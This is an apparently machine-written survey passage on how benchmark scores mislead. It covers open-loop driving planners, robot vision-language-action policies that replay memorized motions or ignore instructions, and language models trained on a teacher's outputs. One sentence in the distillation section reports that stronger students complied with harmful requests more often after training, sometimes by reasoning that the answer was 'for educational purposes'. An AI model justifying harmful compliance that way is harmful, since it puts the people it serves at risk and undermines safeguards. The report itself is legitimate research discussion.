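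All these results are open-loop, so they do not show how a planner without cameras would drive. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested the network of Zhai and colleagues in a closed-loop simulator, where it completed only 1% of its runs. On recordings of the same traffic, which is more complex than the traffic in nuScenes, it also had the highest displacement error of the five planners compared. The easy scenes in nuScenes were therefore part of the problem, and open-loop tests on harder recordings can reveal some failures.

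### When a better forecast went with worse driving

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares open-loop and closed-loop evaluation on nuPlan, a benchmark made from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Planners in nuPlan receive an exact map and the true positions of all road users, so vision errors don't affect the scores. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner forecasts the human driver's path over eight seconds. The closed-loop score measures safety, progress and comfort while the planner drives in a 15-second simulation. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

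| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic | Closed-loop score, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open: small network given the car's motion and the lane's center line | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| GC-PGP: learned | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver: learned | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN: learned, without the car's own motion | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| IDM: hand-written rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 | 76 |
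| PDM-Closed: simulates 15 variants of the IDM rule and picks the best | 42 | 92 | 93 |

The planners that predicted the human driver's path best tended to drive worst. In one scenario, the planner IDM stayed on the road but chose a different lane from the human, so it scored low on the open-loop test, which compares a planner's predicted path with the recorded one. PDM-Open followed the human's lane at first, but its small errors accumulated until the car left the road.

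More information about the past made this worse, as in the copycat experiments. Dauner and colleagues added two seconds of the car's earlier motion to the input of a version of PDM-Open without the center line. Its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 51 to 38.

Dauner and colleagues' final planner shows that the open-loop score can double without any change in how the car drives. The software that turned plans into steering used only the first two seconds of each plan. They kept those two seconds from PDM-Closed and let a network adjust the remaining six to resemble human driving, which raised the score from 42 to 84.

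These results do not prove that hand-written rules drive better than learned planners in general. PDM-Closed chooses between its variants with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score, which gives it an advantage on this benchmark. It also depends on exact maps and positions, which a real car may not have. The simulated traffic is also unrealistic, because other cars either ignore the planner's car or react too passively.

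### Scoring what a plan would do

A planner can differ from the human driver and still be safe, for instance by changing lanes a second later. *NAVSIM* (2024) therefore scores the consequences of a plan instead of its distance from the human's path. The planner receives real sensor recordings once and commits to a four-second plan. A simulator then moves the car along this plan on a simplified overhead map, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

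N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C)/12.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, ½ if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- D is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- P is the car's progress as a share of an estimated safe maximum.
- T is 0 if the car comes too close to a collision and 1 otherwise.
- C measures comfort, from 0 to 1.

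NAVSIM also leaves out easy scenes. On unfiltered recordings, a car that kept its speed and heading scored 79%. After filtering, it scored 22%, while human drivers scored 95%.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that this is still open-loop evaluation, because the planner never has to respond to the results of its own actions. The formula is also lenient toward cars that do not move. A planner that keeps a car stationary when it could safely set off scores 7/12, or 58%, if it meets all the other criteria. A planner with the inertia problem would lose much more of its score on a route it had to finish.

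### What a comparison of eight methods can support

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Of the 15 methods whose published results the paper collects, eight have complete results on both benchmarks.

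| Method | NAVSIM overall | NAVSIM collision measure | NAVSIM progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
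| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| **Rank correlation with driving score** | **0.90** | **0.45** | **0.83** | |

A rank correlation compares only the order of the methods. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks and *n* is the number of methods. For the overall score, Σd² is 8, which gives 1 − 48/504 = 0.90. If the benchmarks were unrelated, a correlation this strong would arise by chance only about twice in 1,000 comparisons, so eight methods are enough to show that the rankings are related.

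There are too few methods to show how strong the relation is. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.5 to 0.98 for the overall score and from −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision measure. Because the intervals overlap so much, the data do not establish that the overall score predicts driving better than the collision measure does. Removing a single method, SafeDrive, raises the collision measure's correlation from 0.45 to 0.67.

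All eight methods score between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision measure, so it barely distinguishes them, though a planner that often crashed would score noticeably lower. The low figure for collisions therefore does not mean that avoiding them is unimportant.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume eight independent methods drawn at random. Hydra-MDP, Hydra-NeXt and DriveSuprim share several authors, and every method in the table was successful enough to publish. The methods also differ in their sensors and image networks, which may affect both scores. Repeated Bench2Drive runs of the same model can differ by about five points, more than the gap between Hydra-NeXt and VADv2.

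SafeDrive is the main exception to the pattern, with the third-best overall score on NAVSIM but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, but that explanation fits their data poorly. They note that Bench2Drive can multiply a score by 0.7 for driving too slowly, but they also say that the version of the driving score used in this comparison leaves out that penalty and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both drove better in CARLA.

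Wang and colleagues compared plain displacement error with a stricter driving score, using a different set of seven methods. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two, although the seven pairs of results they list give −0.14. A useful error measure should have a strongly negative correlation with driving score, but with seven methods neither value is distinguishable from zero. UniAD had the lowest displacement error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

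### Making recordings more informative

Shifted views, which Pomerleau and NVIDIA used for training, can also serve as a test. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, used this idea to build the second version of NAVSIM. It works as follows:

1. Before any planner is tested, a program reconstructs each recorded scene in 3D. It renders the views from positions around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds, up to two meters to either side and at various distances along the road.
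2. The planner makes a four-second plan from the original recording and receives a score for it.
3. The planner makes a new plan from each rendered view and receives a score for each.
4. The program averages the scores from step 3, giving most weight to the views nearest to where the first plan would have taken the car, and multiplies the average by the score from step 2.

A planner that drifts left is judged mainly on whether it can recover from positions on the left. Because all the views exist beforehand, the planner can process them in parallel instead of waiting for a simulator to draw each frame.

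Cao and colleagues compared this score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners (37 rule-based and 46 learned). The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 when only a single plan from the original recording was scored. Displacement error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score.

However, the closed-loop simulator supports only planners that receive exact positions and maps, so the comparison did not test whether flaws in the rendered images affect planners that use cameras. The two scores also have similar formulas, since NAVSIM's is adapted from nuPlan's. Some of the agreement may therefore come from measuring the same things, such as progress and collisions, in the same way.

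*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) keeps the original recordings but weights the errors differently. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so the method gives more weight to errors on frames where the model is uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, it runs the model several times on each frame with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

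The tests covered 82 versions of one driving model on CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometers, which were much harder than the routes in the 2018 study. The two best forward-camera measures from 2018 predicted driving score less well here, with correlations of only 0.22 for the wrong-direction measure and 0.56 for the relative one. The uncertainty-weighted error had a correlation of 0.69, compared with about 0.61 for the best earlier measure. Estimating uncertainty from several separately trained networks raised the correlation to 0.80 but required more computation. NAVSIM's score also predicted driving less well here than it had on nuPlan.

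The improvement is promising but modest. The new measure combines several errors with adjustable weights, which gives it an advantage over fixed measures unless the weights are chosen on models other than the ones being tested. Aich and colleagues also tested it on small robot vehicles in the real world. It was the best predictor in short, staged scenarios with traffic lights and moving toys, but on longer outdoor routes the plain average error in steering and speed predicted the driving score better.

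### Which recorded-data scores are worth using

Displacement error is most useful for comparing versions of the same model. Wang and colleagues cite a study by the self-driving company Waymo, in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell together as one family of models grew. This relation did not hold across different architectures, which may explain why ordinary errors had some predictive value for the 82 related models but almost none for the 83 more varied planners. Even within a family, a model that has learned to rely on the car's own motion can go undetected, so a blank-camera test is an easy addition.

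Scoring a plan by its consequences is more informative across different kinds of planner, especially if the scoring includes views from off the human driver's path. These scores separate weak planners from strong ones better than they distinguish between the strongest. The top three methods on NAVSIM scored within two points of each other, but their driving scores ranged from 67 to 89.

Scores from recordings can't show how other drivers would respond to the planner, or whether small delays and deviations would build up over a long route. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats NAVSIM-style results as indirect evidence and recommends combining a test on real recordings with a closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts. A closed-loop simulator has its own weaknesses, such as unrealistic images and traffic, so agreement between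 the two tests is stronger evidence than a high score on either alone.

Some recent work follows this approach. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) trains planners on NAVSIM data and evaluates them on NAVSIM and in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with photorealistic images and reactive traffic. Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) still use the older practice in *WorkIng*, where they compare planners in highway work zones by displacement error and collision rate over the next two seconds of recorded driving.

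## Do robot policies with high benchmark scores replay memorized motions?

The planner that matched human drivers without seeing the road completed almost no runs when it had to drive. Robot arm policies can have a similar weakness, which even closed-loop tests can fail to reveal if every test scene closely resembles a training scene.

Many current robot arms run vision-language-action models, which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on large amounts of images and text, then train it further by behavior cloning on robot demonstrations. Some models, such as Physical Intelligence's Pi0 and Pi0.5, add a second network, the action expert, which turns the first network's features into action chunks. Developers hope that what the first network learned about objects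 and words will carry over to tasks the demonstrations never showed.

Robot researchers have good reason to judge these policies by rollouts. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), often called the robomimic study, compares success in simulation with validation loss, the loss on held-out demonstrations. On the Square task, the best policy saved during training succeeded in 80.7% of rollouts, but the one with the lowest validation loss succeeded in only 2.7%. On the Transport task, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. Success often rose while validation loss got worse, and using more validation data did not fix the mismatch. Choosing the best policy by its rollouts slightly inflates its success rate, but not enough to explain gaps this large.

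### LIBERO and its familiar scenes

*LIBERO* (2023) introduced a set of simulated tasks for studying how robots transfer knowledge from one task to another. It has since become the standard benchmark for vision-language-action models. Researchers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each, which *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) also describes:

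- Spatial: the robot picks up one of two identical black bowls and places it on a plate. The bowl's location tells the robot which one to take.
- Object: the robot puts one grocery item, such as ketchup or milk, in a basket and leaves the others.
- Goal: all ten tasks share one scene, with a stove, a cabinet and several objects, and differ only in what the robot should do.
- Long, also called LIBERO-10: the robot carries out longer tasks, such as putting two moka pots on the stove.

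Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations and a set of saved starting scenes. A full evaluation usually runs 50 rollouts per task, or 2,000 in total. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists average success rates of 94.2% for Pi0, 96.9% for Pi0.5 and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of the open model OpenVLA.

The test tasks have the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as the training tasks. According to *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), only the starting positions vary, by amounts too small to notice. A high score therefore shows that a policy can finish a familiar task without drifting too far off course, but not whether it would move differently if the task required it.

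### Moving the objects

Zhou and colleagues built a set of perturbation tests, rollouts that change one feature of a familiar task: the objects' appearance, the objects' positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. The position test swaps the objects' positions, and the task test asks for a different object or action in the same scene.

Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, reproduce the results from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Averaged over the four suites, the success rates are:

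| Model | Appearance | Positions | Wording | Task | Surroundings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 0% | 97% | 0% | 68% | 52% |
| Pi0 | 91% | 0% | 91% | 0% | 39% | 44% |
| Pi0.5 | 96% | 21% | 96% | 1% | 53% | 53% |

Pi0 and Pi0.5 score within three points of each other on ordinary LIBERO, but they differ when objects are moved. In those rollouts, Pi0.5 succeeded 38% of the time on the Goal suite and between 8% and 20% on the other three suites. Pi0 and OpenVLA never succeeded on any of the four.

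Most of this does not show in the overall column. A policy that repeated the motion from the demonstrations could still pass when a bowl changes color but stays in the same place, when the instruction is reworded, or when only the background changes. Passing those tests would give it 60% overall without ever adapting its motion. Singh and Kanjilal therefore separate the tests that require a new motion from those that do not. OpenVLA averages 95% on appearance and wording but 0% on positions and task, although its overall score of 52% suggests moderate robustness.

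Zhou and colleagues also give examples that look like replay. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they put a can of soup there, the robot picked up the can.

However, exact replay cannot explain all of Pi0.5's behavior. Singh and Kanjilal tested it on LIBERO-PRO scenes that shift the target object by increasing distances. Along one axis of the table, it succeeded in 91% of rollouts at 7 centimeters, 60% at 14, 40% at 21, 11% at 28 and none at 35. The 35-centimeter shift put the object out of reach in five of the ten tasks, but Pi0.5 also failed the other five. A gripper that repeated the recorded motion exactly would miss an object that had moved 14 centimeters, so Pi0.5 must adjust to what it sees, but only within a limited distance of the demonstrated positions.

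### Changing the camera and the robot's starting pose

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of perturbation. The results for five of the models show how unevenly robustness is distributed (success rates in percent):

| Model | Original | Camera angle | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
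| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| Pi0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Pi0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Pi0-FAST has the lowest original score of the five policies but handles a new camera angle best. OpenVLA-OFT relies heavily on its wrist camera to handle the new angle, because the wrist camera's view stays the same when the camera beside the table moves.

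Changing the arm's starting pose tests for replay more directly. The objects don't move, so a policy that repeats the same movements from a new starting pose will end up in the wrong place. Pi0's score fell from 94.2% to 6.6% on this test. Failures from a new camera angle are harder to interpret, because a policy trained with one fixed camera may locate objects wrongly even if it uses their positions to guide the arm.

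Fei and colleagues also tested the two parts of the layout change separately. For five of the models, adding distracting objects lowered success only slightly, but moving the target lowered it considerably. The policies had learned to ignore clutter but still relied on the target's usual position. They did use the camera images, though. When the researchers replaced every image with a black frame, success fell to nearly zero.

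### Naming a different object

The wording tests seem to show that the models understand language well. Fei and colleagues suspected instead that the models barely used the instruction, and tested this by leaving it blank. Fang and colleagues did the same and report success rates by suite:

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Normal | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
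| OpenVLA-OFT | Blank | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| Pi0.5 | Normal | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Pi0.5 | Blank | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT does just as well without being told which item to pick up. On the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene, both models score about 10%, which is what a policy would get by always performing the same task. Fei and colleagues also found almost no change for OpenVLA-OFT on the Object suite, but they report a significant drop only on the long tasks.

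A blank instruction is unfamiliar input, so it could lower the score even if the model doesn't normally understand the words. A better test gives the robot a different but valid instruction in the same scene. In their goal-replacement test, for example, Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" and counted only picking up the tomato sauce as success. The success rate fell to nearly zero, and the robots tended to move toward the original target.

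Fang and colleagues extended this test to 50 tasks and recorded which object the gripper touched. Pi0.5 touched the newly named object in 30.8% of rollouts and completed the new task in 13.2%. It completed the original task, which the new instruction did not ask for, in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% and the original one in 78.6%.

The robots might have failed some of these tasks because they lacked skill with the new object. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the original target from one group of scenes and kept the new instructions. Average success across three models rose from 20% to 40%. The robots could therefore perform some of the new tasks but were drawn to the familiar object when it was there.

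These direct tests matter because the zeros in LIBERO-PRO's task column are less certain than they look. Singh and Kanjilal point out that the benchmark writes the new instruction inside a task file but leaves the file's name unchanged, and common evaluation programs take the instruction from the name. A robot may therefore receive the old instruction while the simulator checks for the new goal, in which case it would fail even if it followed its instruction perfectly. It is unclear which leaderboard results this affects. They cite an independent re-evaluation in which Pi0.5 scored 4% on changed tasks with the old instruction and 26% with the new one. Pi0.5 still failed about three-quarters of the time with the new instruction, but its score was well above zero.

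### Why the image can replace the instruction

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the training data to explain why robot policies neglect instructions. A demonstration may contain hundreds of images and actions but only one instruction. If a scene almost always comes with the same instruction, the image is enough to predict what the teacher will do.

Their argument uses conditional entropy, H, which measures how much uncertainty remains about one thing when we know another. Let *a* be the action, *v* the image and *l* the instruction. The lowest average loss that behavior cloning can reach is H(a | v) for a policy that uses only the image, and H(a | v, l) for one that also uses the instruction. The difference between them is

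H(a | v) − H(a | v, l) = H(l | v) − H(l | v, a) ≤ H(l | v).

So the instruction can improve the prediction of the action by at most H(l | v), the uncertainty about the instruction given v. If H(l | v) is at most a small ε, a policy that ignores language can have a loss within ε of the best possible loss.

In the Object suite, each training scene comes with a single target, so the scene is enough to identify the instruction. H(l | v) is therefore close to zero, and a policy that ignores language does almost as well as one that uses it. In the Goal suite, ten instructions share one starting scene. If all ten are equally likely, H(l | v) is log 10, or about 2.3, at the first image, so the policy has to use the instruction. This uncertainty shrinks once the images show the arm moving toward one of the objects.

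This resembles the copycat problem, with the scene as the cue instead of the previous action. The inequality shows that a policy can ignore language with little penalty, but it does not prove that training will produce such a policy. To explain why it would, Xu and colleagues argue that the image-only policy is simpler and therefore easier to learn. The blank-instruction results fit this explanation, since success fell furthest on the Goal suite.

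Many models still respond to language to some extent. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced instructions with random sentences, and Pi0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on the Object suite and from 98.0% to 11.7% on the Goal suite. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the requested object from the internal features of Pi0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a model from NVIDIA. The classifier was almost always right, even though both models usually picked up a different object. Training on the robot tasks had also made these features depend more on the scene and less on the requested object, although Jiang and colleagues do not claim that this change caused the failures.

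### Do real robots behave the same way?

Jiang and colleagues ran the goal-replacement test in simulation and on real robots, using objects that the robot could see and reach. The table shows which object the robot clearly approached or tried to pick up:

| Model | Setting | Newly named object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Pi0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
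| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The real results closely match the simulated ones, so the failure is not an artifact of LIBERO's graphics or physics.

Fang and colleagues found more mixed results on a real robot arm. They trained Pi0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one main task per scene and a single demonstration of each alternative task. When asked to touch the left or right of three identical cups, the robot did so in only 20% to 30% of trials, because most of its training had used the middle one. But in another scene, it succeeded with a cube in 50% of trials and a basketball in 60%, although it had seen neither during this training. In four of its five failures with the cube, it reverted to the familiar task. Each percentage comes from ten trials, so small differences mean little.

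Models of this kind do not always ignore instructions. In *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark designed so that the robot needs the instruction to choose its target, one policy lifted the named object in 48% of rollouts with the original instruction and in 53% when the researchers named another visible object instead.

If the cause is scenes with only one instruction, demonstrations of other tasks in the same scenes should help. Fang and colleagues tested this on four alternative tasks with their real arm. With no demonstrations of these tasks, Pi0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. One demonstration of each raised this to 8, and two of each raised it to 22.

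They also developed a correction that the robot applies while it acts. It compares the action predicted with the instruction, a_with, to the action predicted from the images alone, a_without, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

With ω = 1 this is the ordinary policy, and a larger ω gives the instruction more influence. Fang and colleagues used ω = 1.5 for Pi0.5. Combined with two demonstrations per alternative task, the correction raised success from 22 to 30 of 40 trials. On their simulated benchmark, it raised average success from 13.2% to 21.7%. Setting ω too high made movements less accurate, and no value of ω can give the policy a skill it never learned.

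### How much have newer methods improved robustness?

#### Predicting what comes next

In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies to predict features of upcoming camera images as well as actions. The part that predicts image features is needed only during training. The added prediction task raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 65.3% to 80.0% for ImageWAM, a policy that had previously learned to generate future images, and from 55.3% to 64.5% for a second policy, FastWAM.

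Before the change, FastWAM scored 97.0% on ordinary LIBERO and ImageWAM scored 92.9%. But ImageWAM scored ten points higher than FastWAM on LIBERO-Plus, so choosing by LIBERO score would have favored the less robust policy. LIBERO-Plus mostly changes what the robot sees or where its arm starts, so a gain there does not show that a policy will follow a new instruction.

#### Training the action expert before adding language

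*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changes the order of training to keep policies from neglecting instructions. The action expert normally starts with random weights and learns from data in which the image is the easiest cue. In APT, it first learns to predict actions from images alone. The researchers then add the instruction and new layers that can use it, and train the whole model.

APT averaged 27% on LIBERO-PRO's position and task tests, compared with 11% for Pi0.5 on the leaderboard. That advantage may not be real, because in the independent re-evaluation cited by Singh and Kanjilal, Pi0.5 scored 27% on positions and 26% on tasks, about the same as APT.

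A comparison on a separate pick-and-place benchmark is more convincing because it uses the same network with and without the first training stage. Adding that stage raised success from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects and from 66% to 92% with unfamiliar containers.

APT's results also show that a policy can fail a position test without replaying a memorized motion. On the Goal suite with moved objects, APT scored 10%, below Pi0.5's 38%. In most cases, it followed the instruction correctly, but it could fail to avoid obstacles.

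#### Demonstrations with rearranged scenes

Singh and Kanjilal changed both the demonstrations and the policy's inputs. Their software divides each human demonstration into phases such as approaching, grasping and placing. It moves the objects to random positions, recalculates the gripper's path relative to each object, and keeps the new demonstration only if it succeeds in simulation. This produced 132,610 training demonstrations, which, like Pomerleau's shifted road images, show situations the human teacher never recorded. A separate vision component gives the policy a list of the objects and their positions.

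The resulting policy, RageVLA, scored 72% overall on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 53% for Pi0.5. On the position and task tests alone, it averaged 55%, compared with 11% on the leaderboard. The re-evaluation again narrows the gap, to 52% versus 26% on changed tasks.

Singh and Kanjilal tested whether RageVLA used the object positions by swapping them in the list while leaving the camera images unchanged. Success on the Object suite fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, even in the original layouts, where a memorized motion would have worked. In the displacement test, with the target 28 centimeters from its usual place along one axis of the table, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of rollouts and Pi0.5 in 10.5%. At the same distance along the other axis, RageVLA succeeded in 49.5% and Pi0.5 in 7%.

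RageVLA is weaker when objects look different. It averaged 72% on the appearance tests, compared with 96% for Pi0.5, because the new demonstrations did not vary colors or textures. All its results come from simulation, and its vision component recognizes only LIBERO's objects. Singh and Kanjilal did not test the new data and the new inputs separately, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

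#### Learning without demonstrations

*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses no imitation in its robot training. It trains a general reasoning model, Qwen3.8-27B, by reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. Before each movement, the model examines the camera images and reasons in text about what to do. It is rewarded only for completing the task.

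The trained model succeeded in 74.4% of ordinary LIBERO rollouts, well below Pi0.5's 96.9%. But on LIBERO-PRO it scored 57.4% on changed tasks, where Tang and colleagues cite a published Pi0.5 score of 0.75%, and 57.5% with moved objects, where they cite 20.8%. Even compared with Pi0.5's re-evaluated score of 26% on changed tasks, their model did about twice as well. Pi0.5 still did better when only the wording or the objects' appearance changed, as we would expect if the demonstrated motion was still correct.

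This comparison changes the base model, the training method and the use of reasoning at once, so it does not show which made the difference. Reasoning does matter for this model, because its success on LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9% when the researchers set it to reason less. Reasoning also makes it slow, at about 4.3 seconds per movement on a fast server chip.

On a real two-armed robot it had never controlled, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, while the original Qwen model succeeded in none. With only 30 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate is wide, from about 42% to 75%.

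## Do language models trained on a teacher's outputs fail in the same way?

Robot policies can score well by repeating demonstrated motions. A language model can do something similar by writing answers that read like its teacher's but lack the teacher's knowledge. Drift is also a problem in long answers and tasks with many turns, because the model has to continue from its own earlier text.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

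In early 2023, developers found they could build a chatbot cheaply by fine-tuning a freely available model on ChatGPT's answers. The makers of one such model, Vicuna, put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using up to 150 million tokens of conversations people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written them. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

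The results were different on questions with known answers. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, which tests facts found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Imitation data | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation made the models less accurate and did not improve their scores on the coding and general knowledge tests. Narrow imitation worked much better. With about 6,000 examples, the larger model closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT.

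The crowd workers were probably responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the imitator also used a list 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the original model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. In one example, the imitator explained the difference between two learning algorithms using the same layout as ChatGPT (an overview, a list and a summary), but the explanation was wrong. When GPT-4 acted as the judge, its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

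The training objective helps explain this. Lists and a confident tone recur throughout the conversations, so a model can learn them from a small sample, while any particular fact may appear once or never. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, which used roughly 1,000 times as much text. Imitation can even encourage a model to make up facts. If the teacher states facts that the student never learned, the student can learn to make similar statements without learning to tell whether they are true.

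### Copying a way of reasoning

By 2026, developers were starting from much stronger models and often training them on a teacher's full reasoning, keeping only solutions with correct answers. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning), Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 math solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. They also tried the same solutions with the reasoning removed, and reasoning about Countdown, a simple arithmetic game.

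| Test | Before training | Math with reasoning | Math without reasoning | Countdown with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition math) | 14.7% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 41.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5% | 55.1% | 40.3% | 43.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 44.1% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 53.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 61.3% |

The student improved at programming and science although its training data contained only math. Reasoning about a toy game helped too, so the student must have learned something more general than how to solve particular problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that it learned procedures such as checking a result and going back after a dead end.

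Smaller students still showed the weakness seen in 2023. Given the same data, they tended to write longer answers, copying the length of the teacher's reasoning, but they improved little or got worse, even at math. The stronger students became less safe after training, complying with harmful requests more often, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes".

*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) compares students with their teachers on held-out problems. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train several specialist teachers from one starting model, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of that model on the specialists' successful outputs. Across four models and two sets of tasks, the student recovered about 95% to 99% of the specialists' improvement.

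That figure covers the kinds of task the teachers had trained on. Outside them, performance usually fell, and it fell most when the teachers were larger than the student. A 1.7-billion-parameter student recovered 99% of the advantage of 8-billion-parameter teachers on three agent tasks, but lost an average of 14.8 points on other tests, compared with 5.4 points when its teachers were its own size. A student can now match its teacher on the tasks it was taught, which the broad imitators of 2023 could not do, but a high score on those tasks is still weak evidence of how well it will do on others.

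### Does fine-tuning memorize while reinforcement learning generalizes?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (RL is reinforcement learning), Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model under one rule and tested it under another. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions and then had to answer with "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule. The table gives success under the changed rule, measured per game for the cards and per step for navigation.

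| Task | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning left the model worse than before in all four cases. Every training prompt stated the same rule, so the model may have learned to ignore it, as some robots learn to ignore their instructions. This doesn't explain why reinforcement learning did better, since its prompts also stated a single rule. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already produces, and *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) cites studies in which reinforcement learning changed the original model less than fine-tuning did. More of the model's ability to read a new rule may therefore have survived.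 Reinforcement learning also depended on fine-tuning here to first give the model a stable output format.

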